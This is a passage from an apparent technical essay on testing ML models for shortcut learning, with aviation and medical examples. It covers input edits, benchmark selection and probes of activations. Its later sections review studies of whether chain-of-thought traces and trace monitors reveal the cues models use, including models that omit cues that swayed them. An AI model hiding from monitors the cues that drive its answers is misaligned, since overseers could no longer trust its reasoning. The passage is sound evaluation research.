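All of this assumes that a model will face unfamiliar conditions. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest avoiding such conditions where possible. They describe an image network that finds the runway during landing, developed at Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. Xwing's airline flew to 65 airports, so the developers proposed training the network on the runways at all of them and at any airports the aircraft might divert to. They call this "healthy" overfitting. They still wanted some generalisation, since about a fifth of the development data came from other runways.

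This approach can make some shortcuts harmless. Suppose the network recognises one runway partly by the car park beside it. The car park wouldn't help at an unfamiliar airport, but the aircraft will only land at familiar ones. It is a reliable guide to that one runway unless it is built over.

Consecutive images from one landing are nearly identical, so Durand and colleagues put all the images from each landing in either the training data or the final test data. A separate team holds the test images. If the network fails on some of them, that team tells the developers what kind of conditions caused the failures but does not give them the images for training.

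Operators can also narrow the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In one example, the target was at most one failure in 10,000 approaches, but a deliberately short simulator search produced an estimate of 58 in 10,000. The operator could then use the network only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it was more reliable.

A model trained on images of every runway it will use may still meet conditions it has not seen. TaxiNet's tests used a single runway, and the aircraft's own shadow still caused failures. Combining 65 runways, 12 hours of daylight and six types of cloud gives 4,680 combinations, before counting rain, snow or fresh paint. Xwing's real training images came from 45 flights. The developers added 5,000 synthetic images and artificial fog, rain and snow, which helps only as far as the artificial conditions resemble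 the real ones.

Coverage is much harder to achieve for engine faults. In *A Task Decomposition Framework for Aircraft Health Diagnosis*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sensor records from a fleet of Cessna 172s. Their model is not a language model. The most common classes had more than 2,000 flights each, but the rarest had fewer than 15, too few to show a fault in every season, phase of flight and style of flying. An engine reading can also be normal in one phase of flight and a warning sign in another. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that ignores flight conditions may learn spurious correlations and mistake a normal response for a fault.

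The flight school could still use coverage by collecting reports of each common fault from every workshop, so that the model could no longer infer the fault from the workshop code. It could also restrict the model to those common faults and leave the rest to a mechanic. But the school cannot tell whether a fault is on its list until somebody has diagnosed it, whereas an aircraft can use its position to check whether it is approaching a listed runway.

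## Tests that remove or alter the evidence

Fremont and colleagues determined how the aircraft's shadow affected TaxiNet by turning off only the shadow. Developers can similarly test a reasoning model by editing a case and comparing the model's answers before and after. A preserving edit leaves the relevant evidence intact, while a destructive edit alters or removes it. A partial-input test withholds part of the case.

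### Three edits to one X-ray

If a patient at hospital A has pneumonia and an X-ray with the "portable" mark, a model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the mark will both answer "pneumonia". Editing the image can distinguish the two models.

| Edit | Right answer now | Model that reads the lungs | Model that follows the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black out the lungs, keep the mark | Nobody can tell | Declines or guesses | Pneumonia |
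| Erase the mark, keep the lungs (preserving) | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Put in a healthy patient's lungs, keep the mark (destructive) | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |

When the lungs are blacked out, the referral note must also be removed, because any cough or fever it mentions is real evidence of pneumonia. The test also needs many patients, since a sound model forced to guess will sometimes answer "pneumonia". Across all the patients, a sound model's accuracy should fall to what guessing can achieve, which is not always 50%. If 30% of the patients have pneumonia, a model that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time.

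No single edit can show that a model uses the right evidence. A model that calls every X-ray positive, as LLaVA-Med did with some wordings, keeps its answer when the mark is removed but gets it wrong when the lungs are edited to look healthy. An edit that preserves the correct answer also has to change the right cue. Rewording the referral note, for example, doesn't test whether the model relies on the mark. Blacking out the lungs can reveal a shortcut even if nobody suspects the mark, because a model that still does well must be using something else. But a poor score on that test doesn't prove that the model normally uses the lungs, because it may just behave oddly on an image unlike any it has seen.

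Erasing the mark can leave a smudge that itself affects the model's answer. A hospital could check for this by also erasing an area of the same size elsewhere on the image, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches for comparison.

### Answering without the image

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld parts of 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions that come with images. They averaged the results over 13 configurations of open models from the Qwen and MedGemma families. Guessing would score about 22%.

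| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

The 13 open models listed in the study's appendix average only about 52% with everything, 47% without the image and 28% from the options alone. The pattern is the same as in the headline figures, but those may cover a different set of configurations. GPT-5.4, which is not in the average, scored 73.3% with everything, 61.6% without the image and 32.1% from the options alone.

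The open models' scores fell by less than nine points when the images were removed. A good doctor could answer many of the questions from the symptoms and test results described in the text, so this isn't necessarily a sign of shortcuts. The options-only score is harder to explain without shortcuts, because someone who has not read the question should have no way to beat 22%.

Fine-tuning can make such cues much more useful to a model. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer using only the options and details such as their length and the name of the dataset. On held-out questions it scored 38.12% overall, and 57.78% on one dataset where guessing would score 20%. This shows that a model can learn the cues, but not that it relies on them when given the whole question.

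*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter set of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, all of which clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers. The prompt told the models to reply with an option and nothing else, so the other models' guessing is weak evidence of how they would behave in a clinic.

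Without the picture, GPT-5 beat chance by almost 18 points. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, that score fell to 20.0%, which is chance. If GPT-5 had only been favouring common diagnoses, it would probably have kept some of its advantage, so the useful information seems to have been in the original set of options. GPT-5 may have seen the questions during training, since many are online, or the wrong options may have been variations on the right one. With the picture, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

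Their test of option order is less convincing. After they shuffled the options, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the pictures and eight more right with them. They treat the drop as a sign of a shortcut and suggest the rise may be random, but the two changes are about the same size.

### Removing one cue at a time

A matched repair is a preserving edit that removes one suspected cue from a question and keeps its medical content and correct answer. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to repair three faults that help people pass badly written exams: the right option is the longest, a wrong option is easy to dismiss because it contains a word like "always" or "only", or the right option alone has a phrase about location, direction or source. To remove the length cue, GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options and left the right one unchanged.

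The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered the repaired questions instead of the originals. Each model answered every version 20 times.

| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Average of 17 configurations | MedGemma-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the right option | 306 | −6.58 | −9.3 | −1.8 |
| Absolute words in wrong options | 101 | −3.50 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
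| Location phrase in the right option | 101 | −4.77 | −3.7 | −0.5 |

GPT-5.4's losses are all small enough to be due to chance, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the altered options. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the repairs and found 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight.

A repaired question might simply be harder than the original. To find out, Wang and colleagues recorded which wrong options the models chose. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, and someone then lengthens wrong option B.

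| | Right option | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After, if the question is harder all round | 64 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After, if length attracts the model | 64 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The real results resembled the last row. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 percentage points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the questions had simply become harder, models would have chosen the untouched wrong options more often too.

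The lengthened options could have gained because their new wording was more convincing, not because it was longer. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse edit, shortening the right option and leaving every wrong one as it was. The models, which saw only the options in this test, chose the right one 6.79 points less often. In the 71 pairs where the right option was no longer the longest, the longest wrong option gained 4.82 points, although its wording was unchanged. Some of the right option's appeal may have come from the detail it lost, but this is still good evidence that length itself mattered.

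The evidence on location phrases is weaker. In the 46 pairs where only wrong options had changed, the edited ones gained 2.63 points and the untouched ones lost 0.69, though that loss could be due to chance.

A hospital's model may never see a list of answer options in daily use, so these cues matter most to a developer who relies on exam scores.

### A benchmark where models do worse than guessing

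Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 questions, selected from 4,432 candidates and repaired where necessary. Models averaged 26.59% on it when given the image, question and options, 28.47% without the question, 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with the options alone.

A model with no useful cues should still score at least 20% by guessing. The most likely explanation for a score of 5.21% is how the questions were chosen. The study mentions "difficulty and visual-dependence scoring" without explaining it. If that meant keeping questions that models got wrong without the image, the selection guaranteed low scores without the image.

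Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 five-option questions and gets 200 right. If testers discard those 200 questions, the model's recorded score on the other 800 is zero, even though no cues have been removed from them. If it guessed again at random, it would score about 20%. But language models often repeat their mistakes, so a real model's score could stay low.

Adding the question's text to the options lowered accuracy from 12.33% to 5.21%, so the text must often have led models to a wrong answer or to no valid answer. One would expect this from questions chosen because models failed them with the text included. Refusals like GPT-4o's may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues could help determine whether the selection explains the drop by testing models that played no part in it.

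Choosing hard questions can also mean choosing faulty ones. When medical experts classified 70 wrong answers from this work, they attributed 29 to problems with the question or the data, 21 to reasoning, 15 to misreading the image and only 2 to shortcuts. The fall from 53.96% to 5.21% therefore doesn't measure how much models had relied on shortcuts, and a score far below chance doesn't prove that a test is free of them.

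### Taking away the right option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that changes the answer options but not the description of the patient. The researchers took 100 exam questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The researchers prompted all the models to reason step by step, but only DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models.

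| Model | Original | Edited | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.7% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text and table assign the three middle falls to different models, so only their range is certain.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. One objection is that the edited version is harder. In the original, a model only has to find the best option, whereas in the edited version it has to reject every other option, and wrongly accepting one is enough to get the question wrong.

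*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) gives some support to this objection. Accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, but fine-tuning on this format raised it to 57.7%. Much of the loss therefore probably came from the format, although the fine-tuned model might have learned only to choose "None of the above" more readily.

As a control, Bedi and colleagues could also have tested a version with "None of the other answers" in place of a wrong option. The right answer would still be listed, so any fall in accuracy would come from the presence of the phrase. Without that control, the size of the falls is weak evidence of how much the models rely on familiar answers. The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced the same format, and the two reasoning models did better.

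### Changing what the evidence shows

As a destructive edit, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. They left the text unchanged.

| Model | Original picture | New picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

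Gu and colleagues take the drops in score as a sign that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers, but GPT-5 must often have used the new picture, because it chose the new right answer more than half the time. A model that ignored the pictures would have kept choosing the old answer and scored close to zero on the questions it had originally answered correctly.

Gu and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-5's errors were the answer that was correct for the old picture. If most were, the model was probably ignoring the new picture. If the errors were spread over the other options, the new pictures may just have been harder to read, a possibility Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Tracking which wrong options the model chose, as Wang and colleagues did, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

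### Irrelevant sentences and new numbers

Real notes are messier than exam questions. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited 512 MedQA cases in three ways meant to preserve the diagnosis. They scattered ten irrelevant sentences through each case, replaced words with medical abbreviations, or rewrote the case informally. Models had to diagnose the cases in their own words. One clinician checked 51 of the cases with added sentences, and another checked 51 of the informal rewrites. Neither found an edit that should affect the diagnosis.

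| Model | Original | Irrelevant sentences | Abbreviations | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | 28.6% | 33.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 35.9% | 35.5% |

The changes for the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 could all be due to chance. However, Cai and colleagues' statistical test did not compare each case with its own edited version, and a test that did might have detected smaller effects. Reasoning did not fully protect Qwen3-32B, which fell from 61.0% to 57.8% in its reasoning mode when the cases contained irrelevant sentences.

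The extra sentences lowered Llama's accuracy because of their content, not their length. When the researchers replaced every character of those sentences with a blank, Llama scored 39.0%, the same as without the sentences. In one case, a man's kidneys were failing two weeks after doctors had put a stent in his heart, and one of the added sentences mentioned his new granite countertops. Llama attributed the kidney failure to silica from the granite and diagnosed a complication of scleroderma. In its trace, gpt-oss-120b dismissed the countertops as irrelevant, and it correctly attributed the failure to cholesterol that had broken loose during the heart procedure.

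This kind of failure is distraction rather than a learned shortcut, since nothing suggests that mentions of countertops predicted a diagnosis in Llama's training data. It still matters to a hospital whose notes are full of such details.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in a simple problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was almost always right with some numbers and almost always wrong with others. These swings mostly disappeared when the question was, for example, how many siblings Alice has, so they did not come from a general weakness in arithmetic or family relationships.

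Reasoning models did better, but the scores of many still swung widely. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8%, compared with 97.3% on the maths benchmark MATH-500. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found similar swings in other models trained on reasoning traces, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning when a familiar puzzle changed slightly.

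The most relevant result for narrow training comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a model that does not reason before answering. After Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of the Alice problem, its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most sets of numbers. It also handled the problem when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on a very similar problem that included both. Changing only the numbers would not have revealed this weakness, so developers should also vary the structure of the test cases. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems cover only a few kinds of variation.

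Newer models are often steadier, but not always. Results for OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied only slightly on the Alice problems, though the models may have seen similar ones in training. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) altered clinical narratives and compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. All four judged clinical urgency equally well under the changes. But in a test of recognising contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five of 40 cases where the other three stayed right. Stronger models have come out since, so a developer would need to rerun the tests on the one it plans to use.

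### Editing a maintenance report

The flight school can adapt all three edits. Suppose one report includes the code of the workshop that supplied most of the broken-baffle cases. In that report, the pilot complains of a hot engine, the readings show one cylinder running hot, and the fault is a broken baffle.

| Edit | Model that uses the readings | Model that follows the workshop code |
|---|---|---|
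| Delete the complaint and readings, keep the code | Asks for more information, or names a common fault | Broken baffle |
| Replace the code with another workshop's | Broken baffle | Probably another fault |
| Put in the complaint and readings from a flight with a failed spark plug, keep the code | Failed spark plug | Broken baffle |

If broken baffles are common, a sound model might name one even when the report is almost empty. The school can check by trying several codes on the same report, since an answer that changes with the code must depend on it.

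The complaint and readings should both come from one real flight in the same type of aircraft. Engine readings depend on one another, so changing one temperature by hand could produce a combination that no real engine could give. A mechanic who hasn't seen the model's answers should confirm the fault, since more than one fault may fit the complaint and readings.

The school should also make preserving edits that produce reports like those it expects to receive. It could convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, move the readings above the complaint, or rewrite the complaint in another workshop's style.

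A model can give different answers when it is run twice on the same report, so the school needs to know how often that happens. If 14 of 100 answers go from right to wrong when the code changes, but 12 do so when the school reruns the unchanged report, changing the code had little effect.

### Where edits can mislead

An edit can produce a case that no one would write. Cai and colleagues inserted abbreviations by matching words automatically, which turned "Two weeks" into "ll wks" in their example and "does" into "doe" elsewhere. Doctors use DOE to mean breathlessness on exertion, so the second edit could appear to add a symptom. The paper doesn't report that a clinician checked the abbreviations, and a model that failed on them might still do well on real notes.

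Experts also have to confirm the right answer after each edit, even when the edit looks simple. If Bedi and colleagues had kept all 100 of their edited questions, they could have marked sensible answers wrong. Expert review can still miss problems. The sentence about countertops was not entirely irrelevant, because silica dust is a risk factor for scleroderma, although choosing a countertop doesn't expose someone to the dust the way cutting one does.

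Preserving edits can test only the cues that somebody suspects. The flight school might change every workshop code and never notice that one workshop rounds its temperatures to the nearest ten degrees. It could look for cues in the headings and layout by training a small model on reports without the complaint and readings, as Wang and colleagues did with answer options. That would still miss the rounding, because the rounding is in the readings.

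## Whether written reasoning and internal activations reveal a shortcut

A reviewer might hope to spot an unsuspected shortcut by reading the model's written reasoning, which could include a remark that portable X-rays usually mean pneumonia. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, among recent papers that use written reasoning, 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treat it as a way to interpret the model.

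A reviewer can rely on the trace only if it reflects the evidence the model used, including the "portable" mark if the model used it, and also affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this effect on the answer as a path from the question through the trace to the answer, as opposed to one that bypasses the trace. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, though they disagree about how to measure this.

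### An audit of medical traces

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on 14 language models, using four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 outputs. They edited the question in some tests and the reasoning trace in others. They class two of the models as reasoning models: HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They prompted the other 12 to reason step by step.

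When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that develops over years of living at altitude, but the model's new trace still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the model chose acetazolamide again.

After each edit of this kind, Xu and colleagues recorded whether the trace registered the change and whether the answer changed. The chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits after which neither happened ("chain" is short for chain of thought, another name for a trace):

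chain-decoupling rate = P(trace does not register the edit and answer does not change)

The edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a symptom or a piece of medical history, or reversed a word such as "mild". A trace counted as registering an edit if it contained the new word or, for negations, any negating phrase. The table gives the share of edits with each outcome.

| Model | Trace registers edit, same answer | Trace registers edit, new answer | Neither changes (chain-decoupling rate) | Only the answer changes |
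|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

(The researchers could not calculate the rate for the three closed models, because they had not stored those models' traces.)

The main problem with this measure is that an unchanged answer is often right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Even in the altitude example, acetazolamide is a reasonable choice, since doctors have also used it for the chronic illness. The evidence against the models is therefore that their traces do not address the edit.

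The altitude trace is clearly faulty because it discusses the wrong illness. But many of the edits changed a patient's age or sex, and a sound trace can leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their word-matching rule would miss a model that used the new evidence without repeating it. They also had a language model judge whether each trace used the edit, which gave a similar overall rate of 74.3%, but this method would still count it against a model if its trace rightly left out an irrelevant detail. The 72.9% therefore doesn't measure how often models overlooked something important, and it is an even weaker measure of how often they used a shortcut.

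The last column of the table is stronger evidence against relying on the traces. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs changed its answer after more than a third of the edits without registering the edit in its trace. The models always chose the most probable next word, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the edit must have affected the answer in a way the trace did not show. These cases also explain most of that model's lower chain-decoupling rate, since its traces registered 13.4% of the edits, only slightly more than the 10.5% for all the open models.

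To test whether traces affect answers, the researchers cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy rose by 1.2 points and the other reasoning model's by 0.5. The answers evidently did not depend much on the exact steps. But the models still had the question in their input and could solve it again, and some of the edits were mild. Changing a number may not matter when the question is which drug to give.

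### When the written steps matter

A model that can recall which drug prevents altitude sickness has little need for written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, then gave a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams, 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic with altered numbers.

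A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went wrong much less often, between 2.7% and 16.8% of the time. Jia and Mu attribute this to its habit of checking its own work. However, they inserted the errors into the explanation the model writes after its trace, so it may still have been able to rely on the original trace.

The best evidence that traces are informative comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a puzzle that the models could solve only by writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found at most three in which the trace neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. With the simplest clues, traces often did not mention the clue.

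A model can get from the "portable" mark to pneumonia without writing out any steps. A shortcut that requires more reasoning should be easier to find in a trace. For example, if a flight school removed the workshop codes and its model inferred the workshop from part numbers and dates, the trace would be more likely to show that inference.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each problem and trace, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well on the simplest clues. Shortcuts may be harder to detect in a pneumonia model, because it can take one and still write a plausible description of the lungs, whereas a maths trace obviously lacks a derivation when the model can't solve the problem.

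The same problem affects measures of how complete a trace looks. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures. A pneumonia model that relied on the mark could also do well on both.

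### Whether models mention the cues they use

A more direct test adds a cue that points to a wrong answer, keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and checks whether the trace acknowledges the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open reasoning models and found 10,276 such cases. The traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the cue more often.

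How often the traces acknowledged the cue also depended on the kind of cue. The rate was 79.4% when the cue was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. These rates also depend on how the cases are classified. A second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases.

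Reviewers who see only the final response will miss far more than those who also read the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed an open reasoning model's answer. The model acknowledged the cue in its trace but not in its response in 55.4% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a similar test with three reasoning models and 8,627 medical questions. They added either a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The bare assertion was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after a made-up claim.

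It was also harder to notice. On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's responses left out the assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of the responses that left it out gave the wrong option. OpenAI does not release the model's full traces. The traces that the researchers could read mentioned the added text 81% to 98% of the time, though this includes cases where the model considered the text and rejected it. Another language model, told what to look for, caught up to 78% of the misled answers when it read an open trace but at most 32% when it read a response, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

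A cue can influence the trace without appearing in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model had reached the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer now had to come from the text of the trace. With made-up claims, the wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through, and with bare assertions about 70% of the way. The trace affected the answer, but a reader would have seen only a poor medical argument and not what had prompted it. (Some of the late rise with assertions may be normal, since any trace points more clearly to its answer near the end, and the researchers had no comparison without a cue.)

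Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models, none of them reasoning models, by having each answer the same question many times. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the cue was in the question's metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

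Their distinction suggests an easy check for developers, though it doesn't help a doctor who reads one trace for one patient. The flight school could generate many traces for each report and search them for workshop codes, headings and other details that should not matter. A trace that uses such a detail as a reason is worth following up with an edit, but finding no such traces is only weak reassurance.

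All of these experiments put the cue in the prompt, but a model learns a shortcut during training and may treat it as ordinary medical knowledge. Young cites a closer comparison by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models use hints more, but the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their traces. If models mention shortcuts learned from a hospital's data just as rarely, reviewers who read the traces will miss nearly all of them.

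### Reading and removing a cue inside the model

A developer with access to the model itself can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a case. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. To look for the "portable" mark, the hospital would take several hundred X-rays, make a copy of each with the mark added or erased, and record the activations h at one layer for both versions. It would then fit

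probability that the mark is present = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The paired copies matter because marked patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Without them, the probe might learn to read the disease instead.

If the probe works on new patients, the model's activations contain information about the mark, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. A model that bases its diagnosis on the lungs may still register a word printed on the image. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to recover which answer a hint had suggested, using only cases whose traces did not mention the hint. For two of their three models, the probes were right more than 86% of the time. Accuracy was also high when the model had not followed the hint.

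A probe can also detect a different property from the one it was designed to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, entirely because the tasks had different formats.

To find out whether the model uses the cue, the hospital has to change the signal and see whether the answers move. If w has length 1, it can remove the signal by replacing h with

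h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe now gives the same output for every image, and the model completes its answer from h′. Suppose the model had been diagnosing pneumonia in healthy patients whose X-rays carry the mark. If many of those diagnoses disappear, and removing a random direction of the same kind has much less effect, the model was using the mark. The hospital could instead replace the activations with those from the copy without the mark.

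Signals in a model's activations sometimes affect its output and sometimes don't. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe told true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but removing its signal changed only three of the model's outputs, no more than an unrelated control did. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that models judging a solution tended to excuse flawed steps if the final answer was right. Replacing the activations for the right answer with those for a wrong one made the models excuse fewer flaws, which suggests that this signal did affect their judgments.

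If removing information about the cue from the activations doesn't change the answers, the model may still be using the cue. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that common removal methods assume the information is stored linearly, so information stored in a more complicated way could remain. The information may also survive in other layers. A probe that fails to find a cue is informative only if it had enough data to detect one.

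Another approach is to train the probe on whether the model used the cue. Mirtaheri and Belkin had the model answer each question with and without a hint, and labelled the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Their probes predicted these cases before the model had written any of its trace about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole trace, and they did better once the trace was complete. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger model might have narrowed the difference.

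Training such a probe still requires edited cases, and a hospital that has those can directly compare the model's answers to the original and edited versions. Once trained, though, the probe can flag a new patient's case from a single run, without anyone editing the image.

A model's activations can also contain relevant evidence that the model doesn't use. *MedProb* (2026) trained probes to answer medical questions from the activations of models that process images. On a set of pathology questions, probes on the last ten layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged about 82% accuracy, while the model answered 62.4% correctly. Some of this difference may come from the probes' training, which could have taught them patterns in the dataset as well as how to use the information in the activations.

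### Chest drains in MedCLIP

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A model can therefore score well by detecting the tube, even though the model is most needed for patients who have not yet been treated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that was trained to match chest X-rays with medical text and does not write reasoning traces.

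Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image encoder, trained them to detect a collapsed lung, and tested them on 25,596 X-rays from the NIH. The final probe's AUC was only slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on images without (0.812). An older network they cite, trained on images from the same collection, scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

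Pedersen and colleagues also measured each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network. After that, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung but stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it was higher for those with a drain. The researchers see this as a sign of a shortcut, because earlier work found that cues confined to one part of an image, such as an added red square, affect the later layers.

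The evidence is weak. Most of the divergence is between patients with and without the disease, which a sound model would also show. A higher confidence score doesn't show which way the probe predicted, so it may have been more certain that the patients with drains were healthy. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labeled as having none.

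More fundamentally, the probes detected the disease rather than the drain, and nobody removed a signal from the activations to see how the predictions changed. A stronger test would train a probe to detect the drain, using radiologist-checked labels, and then remove that signal. If MedCLIP's predictions relied on drains, the predicted risk of a collapsed lung should fall for patients with a drain, whether or not their lung has collapsed.

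## Choosing test data on which the shortcut fails

Edits and probes work best on cues people already suspect. Test cases from conditions where a cue no longer accompanies the right answer can expose the model's reliance on it even if nobody suspected it. To find such cases, a developer has to work out how the model's future use will differ from its training data.

### Splitting by what will change

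A grouped split puts all the cases from one hospital, aircraft or other group into either the training set or the test set. The right grouping depends on what will change when the model is deployed.

| What will change | Cases to keep out of training | Shortcut this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | All patients from at least one hospital | The "portable" mark |
| Scanner | All images from one type of scanner | The scanner's typical contrast |
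| Period | Everything after a certain date | Wording from an old report form |
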